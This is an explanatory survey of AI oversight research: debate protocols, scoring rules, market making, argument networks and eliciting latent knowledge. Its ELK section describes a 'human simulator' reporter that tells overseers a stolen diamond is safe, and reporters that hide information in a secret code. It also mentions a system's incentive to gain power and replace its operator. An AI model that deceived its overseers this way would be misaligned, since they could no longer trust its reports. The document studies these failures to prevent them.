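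If there were few questions, a person could study the old ones and answer the new ones. If there were few old questions but many new ones, people could answer a random sample of the new ones, and a network could learn to predict their answers to the rest. The network would then only have to handle questions like those it was trained on, and people would decide how the old questions inform answers to the new ones.

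The hard case is when there is too much past data for anyone to read. Christiano's solution is to look for a short text Z, a few pages of background assumptions, rules of thumb and estimates. People do two things with it. They say how plausible Z is before seeing the data, and they say what they would predict for a single question *x* if they took Z as given. A network learns to imitate these predictions, while another search looks for the Z that makes

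log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z)

as large as possible, where the sum runs over the past questions *x* and their outcomes *y*. This is Bayes' rule in logarithms, with the work divided up so that nobody has to think about more than one question at a time. People then answer the new questions with the best Z in hand, and the network imitates them.

The example of the machine's two judges shows how this could work. Suppose a person considers two versions of Z, "half of all parts are sound" and "nine parts in ten are sound", and initially thinks the first is nine times as plausible as the second. The records show that nine of ten inspected parts were sound. This result is about 40 times as likely under the second version, so the second is now about 4.4 times as plausible as the first. The person can now judge the machine using a prior of 0.9 that each part is sound, and can explain where that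 prior came from.

If Z were only a few pages written for human readers, predictions based on it would be no better than a person's. Christiano therefore suggests that Z could be as large as a library, and that debate could be used to find out what it implies. Two AI systems would argue about what to predict for *x* if everything in Z were true, quoting small passages to a judge who had read almost none of it. A similar debate could settle how plausible Z is. The method therefore still needs a good judge, but it gives the judge the assumptions to start from.

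Christiano later became less hopeful about this. To compete with an ordinary neural network, Z has to contain everything useful that the network learned, so he expects it to look a lot like the network's own weights, which people cannot read. He thought this might be extremely hard, and perhaps another way of stating the original problem. He had first imagined a Z much larger than the network, but moved away from that and began with an easier case, where Z is about as large as the network and people have plenty of time to study it.

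A reader raised the different problem that a network answering N questions in training and 10N afterwards could give a disastrous answer about once in 10N questions and probably get through training unnoticed. Christiano agreed that his method only ensures good answers on average, and that failures this rare have to be dealt with by another method.

### Whether enough evidence overcomes any prior

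The common reply that the starting point stops mattering once there is enough evidence is partly right. With independent evidence, two judges who start with different probabilities stay the same distance apart in log-odds but end up with nearly the same probability. This would happen, for example, if one judge started at 50% and another at 1%, and both considered each new piece of evidence four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

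| Pieces of evidence | Judge who starts at 50% | Judge who starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 1 | 80% | 4% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 72% |
| 8 | 99.998% | 99.8% |

This fails if a judge gives the truth a prior probability of zero, because no finite amount of evidence can raise it. It also fails if the judges interpret the evidence differently. One judge of the holiday debate may take an advertisement for fast passports as a good sign, while another thinks that fraudsters advertise most when the real service has stopped. More advertisements will then increase their disagreement. Beliefs about where evidence comes from are also part of the prior, and the evidence itself may not correct them.

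In a debate, both sides produce evidence. If their evidence keeps cancelling out, a longer debate doesn't help, and a judge who started at 1% will finish at 1%. The prior decides the verdict whenever it favours one side by more than the evidence favours the other. This is most likely on close questions and in short debates, such as the one about the machine.

Selected evidence causes a different problem, because there may be enough of it to overcome a prior that was right. Suppose Alice claims that a coin lands heads 90% of the time, Bob claims that it is fair, and both have a record of 1,000 tosses. Alice shows the judge 20 tosses that landed heads. A judge who treats them as a random sample will consider them about 127,000 times as likely if Alice is right as if Bob is. If Bob cannot reply, a judge who initially gave Alice's claim one chance in a thousand will now be 99% sure of it, even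 if the coin is fair.

A judge who knows that Alice picked the tosses won't be fooled, because a fair coin would almost certainly land heads at least 20 times in 1,000 tosses. For that judge, the 20 heads are almost no evidence of bias, and another 20 would add almost none, so Alice could not overcome a wrong prior this way even if her claim were true. She would do better to state the total number of heads and let Bob dispute the count. A biased coin would give about 900 heads and a fair one about 500, a difference large enough to convince either judge.

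## Rewarding accurate predictions

A judge's predictions can be checked against what later happens, but the judge's prior and reasoning can't be observed directly. Several proposals therefore reward accurate predictions. Some would reward the judge for predicting which answer is right, and others would reward an AI system for predicting the judge's verdict or for making people better at predicting.

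### Paying the judge

Suppose a judge thinks Alice's answer has a 70% chance of being right, and everyone will know next month whether it is. The designers ask the judge for a probability q and assign a penalty. Let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

The obvious penalty, the distance between y and q, rewards the judge for exaggerating. Suppose the judge believes Alice has a 0.7 chance of being right. If the judge says 0.7, the penalty is 0.3 if Alice is right and 0.7 if she is wrong, so the expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If the judge says 1, the penalty is 0 if Alice is right and 1 if she is wrong, so the expected penalty is 0.30.

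The Brier score squares the distance, so the penalty is (y − q)². The average penalty for the honest report is now 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while the average penalty for claiming certainty is still 0.30.

| What the judge says | Expected penalty, plain distance | Expected penalty, squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

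The same holds for any belief p, because the expected Brier penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on what the judge reports, and the second is the penalty for misreporting. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) explain that with the plain distance, the best report is 1 for any belief above one half and 0 for any belief below it.

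In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call a scoring rule proper if forecasters can never expect a better score by reporting something other than their true belief. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. The logarithmic score is strictly proper. Its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to what happened, so a judge who gives a probability of 1 to the wrong answer receives an infinite penalty. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, while Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

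A payment like this would discourage what Hobbhahn worried about, a bored judge accepting an argument without checking it. Suppose careful reading would move the judge's estimate from 50% to either 10% or 90%. The expected Brier penalty would fall from 0.25 to 0.09, so if a penalty of 1 costs the judge $10, reading carefully would save the judge $1.60 on average.

The scoring rule does less to deter a judge who has a stake in the verdict. The expected penalty rises with the square of the misreport, so small lies add little to it. A judge who believes 0.70 but reports 0.65 adds only 0.0025, or 2.5 cents when the maximum penalty is $10. Collman's judge, who believes that ruling for Bob could help prevent human extinction, would willingly pay the full $10.

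A proper scoring rule also ensures only that judges report what they believe, and their beliefs can be wrong. Suppose answers like Alice's are right only 20% of the time. A judge who sincerely reports a 0.7 probability that such an answer is right will receive an average penalty of 0.41, while one who reports 0.2 will receive 0.16. But the first judge still expects a penalty of 0.21 and sees no reason to report anything else.

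Designers can use the scores to choose better judges, as long as they compare judges on the same questions. Otherwise a judge who gets easy questions will look better than one who gets hard ones. Weather forecasters try to correct for this with "skill scores", which measure how much a forecaster improves on a simple reference forecast. But Gneiting and Raftery warn that such scores are generally improper even if the underlying rule is proper, though with the Brier score the gain from misreporting fades as the number of forecasts grows.

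The larger problem, as with calibration, is that somebody has to find out the right answer. But the designers can always learn a judge's final opinion by asking for it, so they can reward an AI system for predicting that opinion on any question.

### Market making

Evan Hubinger proposed a variant of debate along these lines in *AI safety via market making*. One model, the forecaster, predicts what the judge will believe at the end. A second model, the adversary, looks for arguments that will move the judge's belief as far as possible from the forecast.

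Suppose the question is whether Bali is a better holiday than Alaska. In the first round, the forecaster predicts the judge will end up 70% in favour of Bali. The adversary says the passport won't arrive in time, and the forecaster lowers its prediction to 25%. The adversary now has more to gain by arguing the other way, so in the second round it mentions the two-week passport service, and the forecast rises to 60%. In the third round, the adversary finds nothing that would change the forecast, so the process stops. The judge has read both arguments and is 60% in favour of Bali.

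In each round, training penalises the forecaster for the difference between its prediction and the judge's final 60%. It rewards the adversary for how far each argument moved the forecast, here 45 points and then 35. After many such questions, the forecaster should predict 60% at once, because it can anticipate both the argument about the passport and the reply. The designers then discard the adversary and put their questions to the forecaster. If a question has more than two possible answers, the forecaster predicts how likely the judge is to give each one.

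The name comes from prediction markets, where a share pays $1 if some event happens, so its price works as a probability. A trader who can influence the event can profit from doing so. If a share costs 40 cents and he can raise the probability to 70%, he buys shares and then raises it. If he can lower the probability to 10%, he bets against the event and then lowers it. When such traders have no profitable trades left, the price must already reflect everything they could do. In Hubinger's scheme the event is the judge's belief, and the traders influence it with arguments. He thinks this may work better than debate on open questions, because the judge in a debate hears the best case for only two positions, while the adversary in his scheme can raise any argument for any position.

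The adversary must care only about the current round. Katja Grace had earlier suggested buying the truth from a liar by paying him whenever his information changes your mind. Christiano decided this wouldn't work, because the liar would hand out what he knows in tiny pieces to collect more money. Hubinger replies that an adversary with no interest in later rounds should immediately reveal everything that pushes in its chosen direction. He also thinks designers could check that an adversary cares only about the current round more easily than they could check for what debate requires. A debater has to plan ahead within one debate but not across debates. It is hard to tell where a model's planning stops, but it should be easier to tell whether the model plans ahead at all.

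Hubinger reported no experiments, and readers raised several objections, including that a judge whose mind no longer changes may still be wrong. Hubinger acknowledges that false arguments might convince the judge more than true ones. He hopes the adversary will expose its own earlier lies, since it earns a reward for each large change in the forecast. To help it do so, he would let it question a saved copy of itself from the earlier round, much as OpenAI's cross-examination rules allowed.

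Another objection was that market making needs far longer transcripts than debate. An example is the judge who can add only two numbers. In a debate, one path through the list is enough to expose a false total, so the transcript grows with the logarithm of the list's length. In market making, the judge has to work out the total from the arguments and has no reason to believe a claim about the sum of half the list, so the arguments must cover every number.

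Hubinger answered that the adversary could quote the forecaster, for example by saying that it gives 50 for the first four numbers and 41 for the last four, so the total is 91. The judge only has to check the last sum. If the forecaster is right about short lists, the adversary can correct it on lists twice as long, and so on. But the judge must then trust the forecaster on sums he cannot check, and the argument may be circular. In the reader's example, the adversary supports the false claim that 8 − 5 = 2 with the forecaster's claim that 2 + 5 = 8, and supports that with the forecaster's claim that 8 − 5 = 2. This cannot happen if every claim depends only on simpler ones, but outside arithmetic it is often unclear which claims are simpler.

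The same reader doubted that the forecasts would settle on the truth. Suppose 1,000 coins lie on a table and 600 show heads. The judge sees only the coins the adversary reveals and counts each unseen coin as half a head, so his first estimate is 500. If there is time to reveal 20 coins and 12 of them show heads, his final estimate is 12 + 980/2 = 502. The forecaster should also predict 502, even if it can see all 600 heads.

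Predicting even this number is difficult if the adversary picks coins at random, because each new coin moves the judge's estimate by half a head. The adversary has a reason to be unpredictable, since it would earn nothing if its choices were predictable. Hubinger objected that such an adversary isn't short-sighted in the sense he requires, because it considers how its habits affect what the forecaster learns. He conceded that nobody yet knew whether training could produce this kind of short-sightedness.

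### Predicting the reviewers of each step

Tor Barstad also wants AI systems to predict human opinions, but about the single steps of an argument rather than its conclusion. In *Alignment with argument networks and assessment predictions*, he asks an AI system to write out its entire argument as a network. Each node contains either an assumption or one step from assumptions to a conclusion, which other nodes can use. A reviewer only has to decide whether a step's conclusion follows from its assumptions, and preferably doesn't know what the whole argument is about. In a toy example, the reviewer agrees that if Socrates is human and all humans are mortal, then Socrates is mortal. Real nodes would be much harder, and Barstad expects that reviewing one might sometimes take 30 to 60 minutes.

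Nobody could review a large network at that rate, so other AI systems predict what reviewers would answer, and people review a few nodes to test the predictions. A "score function" then grades the network. It could give extra weight to reviewers who are hard to fool, and lower the grade of an argument that depends on a long chain of steps. If each of ten steps has a 99% chance of being right and mistakes are independent, all ten are right about 90% of the time. If a second such chain, independent of the first, leads to the same conclusion, at least one is sound about 99% of the time. But two chains can easily contain the same mistake in different words, so the score function also has to estimate which nodes are likely to fail together.

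Barstad's main test of a score function is whether it has "wiggle room". The designers ask an AI system for the best network it can make for a claim and the best one against it. If both get high grades, a high grade is not evidence that a claim is true. Debate also has two sides, but the judge compares them to decide one question, whereas the designers use the two networks to test the score function and can discard it if it fails.

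AI systems could also help to design the score functions and be rewarded for functions that leave little wiggle room. A system could easily cheat by designing a function that gives low scores to every network with an unwanted conclusion. Barstad would therefore restrict the score functions. For example, a function could use only predicted answers to questions from a fixed list, such as whether a term is ambiguous, and its code would have to be short.

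Even an honest score function without wiggle room can be wrong. If nearly all reviewers share a false assumption, there may be a high-scoring network for a false claim and none for the true one. Barstad acknowledges that, although good rules leave little wiggle room, this alone doesn't prove that rules are good. He intends the method for future systems with superhuman abilities. It requires accurate predictions of how people would react to arguments that designers may consider too dangerous to show anyone.

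### Paying for better human predictions

An AI system could be rewarded for improving what people think rather than for predicting it. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) call a statement "enlightening" if it helps people do better on prediction tasks. They describe a theoretical AI system that talks to a human operator in a sealed room. At the end of each conversation, the operator reads a description of a possible event and enters the probability that it will happen. The system's score is the logarithm of that probability if the event happens, and the logarithm of one minus that probability if it doesn't.

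This is the logarithmic scoring rule again, but it now rewards the speaker instead of the forecaster. Suppose the operator initially gives an event a 50% chance, and the system's explanation raises this to 90%. If the event happens, the score is −0.11 instead of the −0.69 it would have been at 50%. If the explanation was a lie and the event doesn't happen, the score is −2.30.

The system must not be able to improve its score by causing the events it has predicted. Cohen and colleagues have it learn from a record of which past events happened, and it expects this record to continue the same way whatever it does. The sealed room is a further safeguard, because without it the system would have an incentive to gain power and replace the operator with somebody better at predicting.

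But if the system can guess which event will come up, it could just tell the operator what number to enter, and the operator would learn nothing else. Stuart Armstrong tried to prevent this kind of shortcut in *True understanding comes from passing exams*. He also worried about true statements that mislead. For example, a system could say that a plan will reduce the number of people with cancer, but omit that this is because everyone will be dead.

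In his scheme, an AI system teaches a person and is rewarded if the person passes an exam:

1. Two AI systems start from the same prior. The designers collect a huge number of yes-or-no questions to which this prior gives a probability of about 50%, and include the opposite of each question.
2. The first system receives new evidence, updates its beliefs and explains them to the person.
3. The designers draw one question at random. The second system, which has seen neither the evidence nor the conversation, puts the question into words that the person can understand.
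4. The person answers. If the answer agrees with the first system's updated beliefs, both systems earn a reward.

The exam has many questions to stop the first system from making the person memorise answers. The second system can't give away the answer because it doesn't know the answer. Because the questions include opposites, a person who always says "no" will be right only half the time. Since an exam after every conversation would be tedious, Armstrong would hold one only occasionally and without warning.

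A reader objected that most of the questions may be trivial. Whether everybody will be dead is one question among billions, so a person could pass nearly every exam without knowing the answer. Armstrong agreed that this was a problem. One suggestion in the comments was a third AI system that looks for questions the first system can answer and the person can't, though it was unclear how to reward that third system.

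Another reader thought that the first system could compress all the answers into a code that has nothing to do with understanding. The reply was that a person has to use the code in their head, which is easier with understanding. This seems right for complicated codes, but a simple rule of thumb that answers 80% of the questions correctly might earn the system most of its reward.

*Humans as a truth channel*, an earlier version of the idea, drew the more basic objection that nothing ties the explanation to reality. The exam in the later version at least tests what the first system believes, but if those beliefs are false, the person who understands them best gets the highest mark.

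### The human simulator

In all of these proposals, a system might learn what people will believe instead of what is true. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the best-known account of this problem. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system contains a predictor that can forecast what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. Some complicated sequences end with the diamond gone and a fake image in front of the camera. The predictor must in some sense have information about the theft, because otherwise it couldn't forecast the image so well.

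To find out whether the diamond is still there, the designers train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions using the information inside the predictor. They train it on simple cases, where people are sure of the answer. Two very different reporters do well in this training. The "direct translator" puts the predictor's information about the diamond into words. The "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer. The two give the same answers until somebody fakes the video well enough to fool a person. Then the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

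If people mislabel even a few of the simple cases, training favours the wrong reporter. Suppose there are 10,000 training questions and people got 100 of them wrong. The direct translator will disagree with 100 labels, while the human simulator can match all 10,000.

Hubinger's forecaster is a human simulator by design. It might still report the truth, because it predicts the judge's opinion after every relevant argument, and the adversary would earn a large reward for pointing out that the image is fake. The forecaster will therefore say that the diamond is gone if an argument would convince the judge of this and keep him convinced. If the evidence is too complicated for him, the forecast will settle on "safe". Barstad's predictions have the same weakness, though a person is less likely to be fooled about one small step than about a whole robbery.

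When the score depends on an event, as in Cohen and colleagues' scheme, a false belief loses points even if many people hold it. But somebody has to record what happened. If that person relies on the camera, they will record that the diamond is safe, and the best way to help the operator predict that record is to say that the diamond is safe.

Armstrong's exam relies on formal definitions rather than human opinions for marking. These definitions must pick out the answers in the first system's model of the world. For the diamond, the designers would need to know which part of the model represents its location. But if they knew that, they could read off the answer directly, so the exam seems to require a solution to the problem the reporter was supposed to solve.

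In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which had published the diamond example, offered prizes for ways to get the direct translator. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. One popular idea resembles enlightening statements, except that the listener is another AI system. The reporter earns a reward if its answers help this listener with some task, such as predicting future observations. True answers should help more than answers that repeat what people already believe.

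However, the reporter and the listener can develop a code. The reporter might put information into its choice of words, or into its answers to questions that people can't settle. Designers can allow only "yes" or "no" and require consistent answers, but observations still won't settle some facts, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. The reporter can answer questions about these facts in whatever way gives the listener the most information. Whether someone has tampered with the camera may be one of these facts, so even a very useful reporter might lie about it. A human listener would have more trouble learning a secret code, which is one advantage of Cohen and colleagues' scheme and Armstrong's.

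These counterexamples describe the worst case. Christiano and colleagues say that if the labels contain no mistakes, it isn't obvious which reporter the training would produce. They prefer not to depend on luck, so they look for a method that would work even if the human simulator is much simpler than the direct translator.

### Questions that never resolve

If answers are expensive but not impossible to find, designers can pay experts to investigate one debate in twenty and multiply the judge's penalty in that debate by twenty. The expected penalty for any report stays the same, so the judge still does best by reporting honestly. This works only if the judge can't tell which debates the experts will investigate. If no expert could ever settle some kind of question, a judge who recognises that kind can report anything without being penalised.

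Designers could instead score judges against each other. The simplest scheme has two judges read the same debate separately and pays them for agreeing. Suppose each judge forms the right impression of Alice's answer 80% of the time, and 90% of such answers are right. If one judge gets a bad impression of this answer, there is still about a 62% chance that the other will approve it, so the first judge can expect to earn more by approving it too, against their own impression.

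Peer prediction, a method from economics, removes this incentive by treating the first judge's report as evidence about what the second judge will say. The designers calculate a 78% chance that the second judge will approve if the first approves, and a 62% chance if the first disapproves. Once the second judge has reported, the first receives the Brier penalty for the forecast based on their report. If the other judge is honest, a judge with a bad impression expects a penalty of 0.237 for reporting it and 0.265 for pretending to approve, so honesty is the better choice. The penalty can be calculated without knowing whether Alice was right.

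To calculate these forecasts, the designers must know how often such answers are right and how reliable the judges are, so the method again requires a known prior. The judges can also collude. If both approve every answer without reading anything, each is penalized only 0.047 per debate, far less than honest judges are. A common remedy is to reward two judges for agreeing about the same debate and subtract how often their reports agree across different debates. Judges who approve everything then earn 1 − 1 = 0. Honest judges in this example agree 68% of the time about the same debate and 62% of the time across different ones, so they earn about 0.06 on average.

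Peer prediction is a reasonable defence against laziness, but it doesn't help when all the judges make the same mistake. If two judges both favour long speeches, their verdicts on the same debate will match much more often than their verdicts on different debates, so they will earn more than honest judges who disagree about hard questions. Adding some debates with known answers could expose such judges, provided the wrong side sometimes gives the longer speech.

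## How much the judge must understand

Paying a judge for accurate forecasts gives them a reason to read carefully, but careful reading doesn't help someone who can't follow the argument. In his critique of debate, Hobbhahn imagines a time traveller who goes back to 1800 and tells a random person, "Today I played Fortnite." An opponent who knows just as much about the modern world says this is false. The person has to decide which of them is right without having heard of video games, computers or the internet.

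Hobbhahn thought debate would work here only under some doubtful assumptions. The claim has to break down into parts that the judge can check in a reasonable time. Checking them could take very long if the traveller has to start with electricity, and some questions might require experiments that last for generations. The judge also has to be able to grasp the ideas in principle. Hobbhahn wasn't sure that anyone understands string theory well enough to judge a debate about it, and he could imagine that something obvious to a future AI might be impossible for any human to understand.

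He also worried that a simple falsehood may be easier to explain than the truth. On rent control and tariffs, for example, he thinks the popular case takes one sentence and the reply takes some economics. Finally, debaters might deceive the judge. A physics professor who knows you well could probably convince you of a claim about physics whether or not it was true.

Rohin Shah replied that the person in 1800 only needs to find the traveller's claim about electricity more plausible than the opponent's denial, and doesn't need to understand electricity. The full case for the claim, built from things that people in 1800 knew or could easily check, might contain 2¹⁰⁰⁰ points, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. But a debate follows only one path through them, which has about 1,000 steps if each point rests on two others.

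This reply relies on what Shah calls a universality threshold. A judge above the threshold can in principle work through any argument, however large, one small step at a time. Nobody has shown where the threshold lies or that people are above it, so this is the same open question that Irving and colleagues left to experiment.

Shah pointed out that when a debater tells a simple falsehood, the opponent can always answer "it's not that simple, because ...". Hobbhahn tried a harder case, in which current physics is fundamentally wrong and both debaters know it. The dishonest debater can argue from the textbooks, while the honest one seems to need a whole new theory. Hobbhahn changed his mind when he saw that the honest debater could point out contradictions in the old theory first and introduce the new one later. He and Shah agreed that everything depends on whether it is harder to lie than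 to refute a lie, and Hobbhahn became more optimistic that it is.

Tyre (2022), in *Briefly thinking through some analogs of debate*, is more pessimistic. Tyre thinks the simple argument for a minimum wage is wrong, but that explaining why might take a slim textbook on supply and demand. A dishonest opponent can then attack anything in the textbook, and an argument is only as strong as its weakest step. One reader replied that a judge is right to be suspicious of long arguments because they are more likely to contain a mistake. That is true on average, but it doesn't help when only a long argument supports the right answer. If every short false objection needs a longer true reply, the honest side may run out of time before the debate reaches anything the judge can check.

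### Checking a step and finding one

Shah distinguishes a strong and a weak version of factored cognition, the idea that Demski tried to do without. In the strong version, a person could find the right way to break up the question, while in the weak version the person could only recognise it once somebody else had found it. Debate needs only the weak version, because the debaters propose the steps. For example, the judge who can add only two numbers doesn't have to think of splitting a long list in half. He only has to see that the totals of the two halves add up to the total of the list.

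A critic pressed Shah on how little the judge would understand under this approach. Suppose an inventor shows your boss a box that supposedly produces electricity forever. You say perpetual motion machines are impossible, but your boss doesn't know what energy is. The inventor plugs something in, it runs, and your boss finds this very convincing.

Shah would break your objection into three claims: nobody can create or destroy energy, electricity is a form of energy, and the box doesn't contain an infinite supply. If the inventor disputes the conservation of energy, the debate moves to how often physicists have tested it and what they found, and perhaps ends with one experiment the boss can carry out. The boss can then give the right verdict without learning why such machines are impossible. Shah considers this a main purpose of debate.

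The critic replied that no practical number of experiments supports such a general law unless the judge already has concepts like potential energy, and that people often fail to explain such concepts to each other. Shah doesn't expect the gap between debaters and judge to grow that large, and would want to keep it small by aligning AI systems in stages. But he admitted that his way of breaking up the argument would probably run into another problem, which Barnes and Christiano call obfuscated arguments.

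### Mistakes that nobody can find

An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a wrong conclusion in which neither debater can locate the mistake. In the prime-counting debate, Bob could expose Alice because he knew which half of the range she had miscounted. Suppose instead that the question is whether a particular 600-digit number is prime. A quick test shows that it isn't, and both debaters have run the test, but nobody knows a practical way to find the factors of such a number. Alice says that it is prime because it has no factor in the lower part of the possible range and none in the upper part. Bob knows that at least one of these two claims is false, but he has to guess which, and if he guesses wrong, he will be disputing a true claim.

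Bob could probably still win this debate by explaining the quick test. Barnes and Christiano were more worried by their physics debates, where they could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they had been studying. These arguments looked much like honest ones. They also give a general recipe for defending a false claim F. Alice picks a statement A that seems about as likely to be true as false, then asserts "A" and "if A, then F". Since F is false, exactly one of these is false, but Bob can't tell which. Alice can split each again in a similar way, and after ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, one of which is false.

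When Bob says there must be a mistake somewhere but can't find it, what the judge should infer depends on how likely Bob was to find a mistake if there was one. Suppose the judge starts out 50% confident that Alice's 1,024 claims are all true. If Bob finds an existing mistake nine times out of ten, his failure should raise the judge's confidence to 91%. If Bob can only test one claim at random, his failure should raise the judge's confidence to only 50.02%.

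So the judge has to know how hard the mistake would be to find, and perhaps only an expert can sense this. Barnes gives the example of a physicist who has worked on many similar problems and distrusts an approach because it feels messy. Bob can't easily justify such a feeling to a layperson. The judge also can't reject every long argument, because honest arguments are often long too, and a dishonest opponent can also claim that there must be a mistake somewhere.

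The problem is worse for knowledge that comes from patterns in data, since there may be no short chain of reasoning to show anyone. Lechner and colleagues think much of AI's advantage over people is likely to come from facts learned about the world in this way rather than from greater computing power.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust a large argument only if it is small enough that random checks would probably find a mistake, or robust enough that its conclusion is wrong only if many of its steps are wrong. UK AISI still lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate needs.

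### An opponent who only estimates

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer require the opponent to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, makes the claims. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely they are. A debate goes like this:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and lists a few subclaims that would settle the question.
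3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim in turn. A random draw with that probability marks the subclaim true or false before he estimates the next one.
4. The marked subclaims imply an answer, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. If Alice said "too low", she receives this number minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", she receives the reverse, and if she said "about right", she receives nothing. Bob's reward is always the opposite of hers.
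5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate continues with that subclaim as the question.
6. In the last round, the judge rules on a single small claim, and this ruling takes the place of the random draws.

If Bob gives the original answer a 40% chance but his estimates for the subclaims imply 70%, Alice can say "too low" and expect to gain 0.3. Bob therefore has to keep his estimates consistent from one round to the next, and his last estimate has to agree with the judge. The stakes grow more than fourfold each round, so an honest Alice who catches Bob late recovers everything she lost earlier. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if a random draw from Bob's first estimate matches her answer, so she does better with answers that Bob has reason to believe.

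Suppose that Alice's argument has 100 subclaims, one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 99% chance of being true. If Alice picks one for the judge and says that 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 when it is true and loses 0.99 when it is false. Since it is true 99 times out of 100, her expected gain is zero. In earlier versions of debate, Bob would have lost by failing to find the false subclaim, but here Alice has to show where Bob is wrong.

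Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that produces estimates she can't distinguish from the truth on average. Bob needs only moderately more computing power than Alice if each round has few subclaims, but the amount he needs grows exponentially with their number. The proof shows only that Bob's strategy exists. Its method for constructing his estimates requires the right answers, so nobody can use it in practice. Training has to find the strategy another way, and the small models that Guan and Hou trained didn't find it. The designers can at least tell whether training has worked, because Alice's average reward stays below a known threshold if it hasn't.

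### Arguments that small errors can overturn

An honest Alice also needs a stable argument to win. An argument is (ε, ρ)-stable if changing the probability of every subclaim by less than ε changes the probability of the conclusion by less than ρε. For example, with ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, changing every subclaim's probability by almost ten percentage points must change the conclusion's probability by less than five.

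The argument about the ten-part machine is not stable. Suppose that all ten parts are sound and Alice says so, but a dishonest Bob gives each part a 95% chance of being sound. His estimates imply that the machine has only a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance of working. Alice can challenge his estimate for only one part, and that estimate is off by only five points. If the conclusion instead depended on the majority result of eleven independent tests, and Bob gave each test a 95% chance of supporting it, his estimates would imply that the conclusion was more than 99.99% likely to be true. To cast doubt on it, he would have to be badly wrong about many of the tests, and Alice could catch him on one of them.

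If an argument isn't stable, an honest Alice may lose, so debate may fail to confirm some true answers. Instability doesn't help a dishonest Alice, because the proof that Bob can hold her to a low reward doesn't depend on stability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say they need stability for usefulness but not for safety.

However, Brown-Cohen and colleagues also propose a way to make arguments stable that does affect safety. Wherever the argument requires a human judgment, the debaters produce several independent pieces of evidence and go by the majority. If the pieces aren't really independent, like two newspapers that repeat the same rumour, the majority can be wrong and a false answer can win. The protocol can't detect this. They say the human judge would have to work out whether the evidence is independent, and they leave open how to do this in general. The judge would then have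 to understand where the evidence came from, which is much more than checking one small claim.

### Choosing what to check at random

In October 2026, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* replaced Bob's estimates with a simpler rule for the same class of problems. Alice lists her subclaims and marks each one true or false. If Bob shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to single subclaims, she loses. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues on that subclaim. This repeats until the judge checks the last subclaim picked.

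Suppose the question is whether a social scientist was right to make a statistical assumption. Everyone agrees that the assumption is justified if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice says that 60 out of 90 do. If the assumption isn't justified, at least 15 of her 60 papers must be bad, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a bad one at random. But if she says that 50 out of 99 do, a single bad paper could overturn the majority, and his chance could be as low as one in fifty.

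When an argument combines its subclaims in more complicated ways, Bob gives each subclaim a weight, so that any set of errors large enough to change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of the weights is the argument's sensitivity, *s*. With 60 papers out of 90, each of the 60 gets a weight of 1/15 and *s* is 4. With 50 out of 99, each of the 50 gets a weight of 1 and *s* is 50. If Bob picks subclaims in proportion to these weights, he has at least a 1/*s* chance of picking a false one whenever the conclusion is false. After *d* rounds, he has at least a 1/*s*ᵈ chance of having followed the mistake to the end.

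Suppose that each paper rests on 90 pieces of evidence in the same way, and each of those on another 90. The bottom level then has 729,000 items, but Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false one in a single debate. About 190 debates would expose a false conclusion 95% of the time. If the judge makes no mistakes about the claims he understands, an honest Alice with a robust argument never loses, so the judge can reject her answer after one loss.

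Bob only has to understand how Alice's subclaims fit together, without knowing which are false, so she can't beat him by hiding the mistake. The guarantee covers every question, while the one for prover-estimator debate holds only on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas in prover-estimator debate Bob's strategy depends on Alice's.

This protocol is also essentially the best possible among those that use the judge only by asking him questions and receiving answers. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves that any such protocol needs on the order of *s*ᵈ questions. In the example, any that is right at least 95% of the time needs at least 58 questions. To do better, designers would have to know something about how the judge reaches his answers, which is difficult when the judge is a person.

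The drawback is that Alice can lose with a true but delicate argument. If exactly 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, she can't use that fact unless the designers allow a sensitivity of 50 and run many more debates. Someone must also confirm that the subclaims, if true, would settle the question. The protocol assumes that people can easily verify this, and lets them reject any breakdown they can't verify. In the example, they have to understand why a majority of papers is good enough evidence for a statistical assumption.

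### Few questions, but hard ones

In each of these debates, the judge rules on one claim. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues study how much of a debate the judge must read to rule on it. They define a question's debate query complexity as the fewest bits of the input and transcript combined that a judge must read to always reach the right verdict. They prove that for an *n*-bit input, reading about log *n* bits is enough for every problem that a polynomial-time judge can decide through debate.

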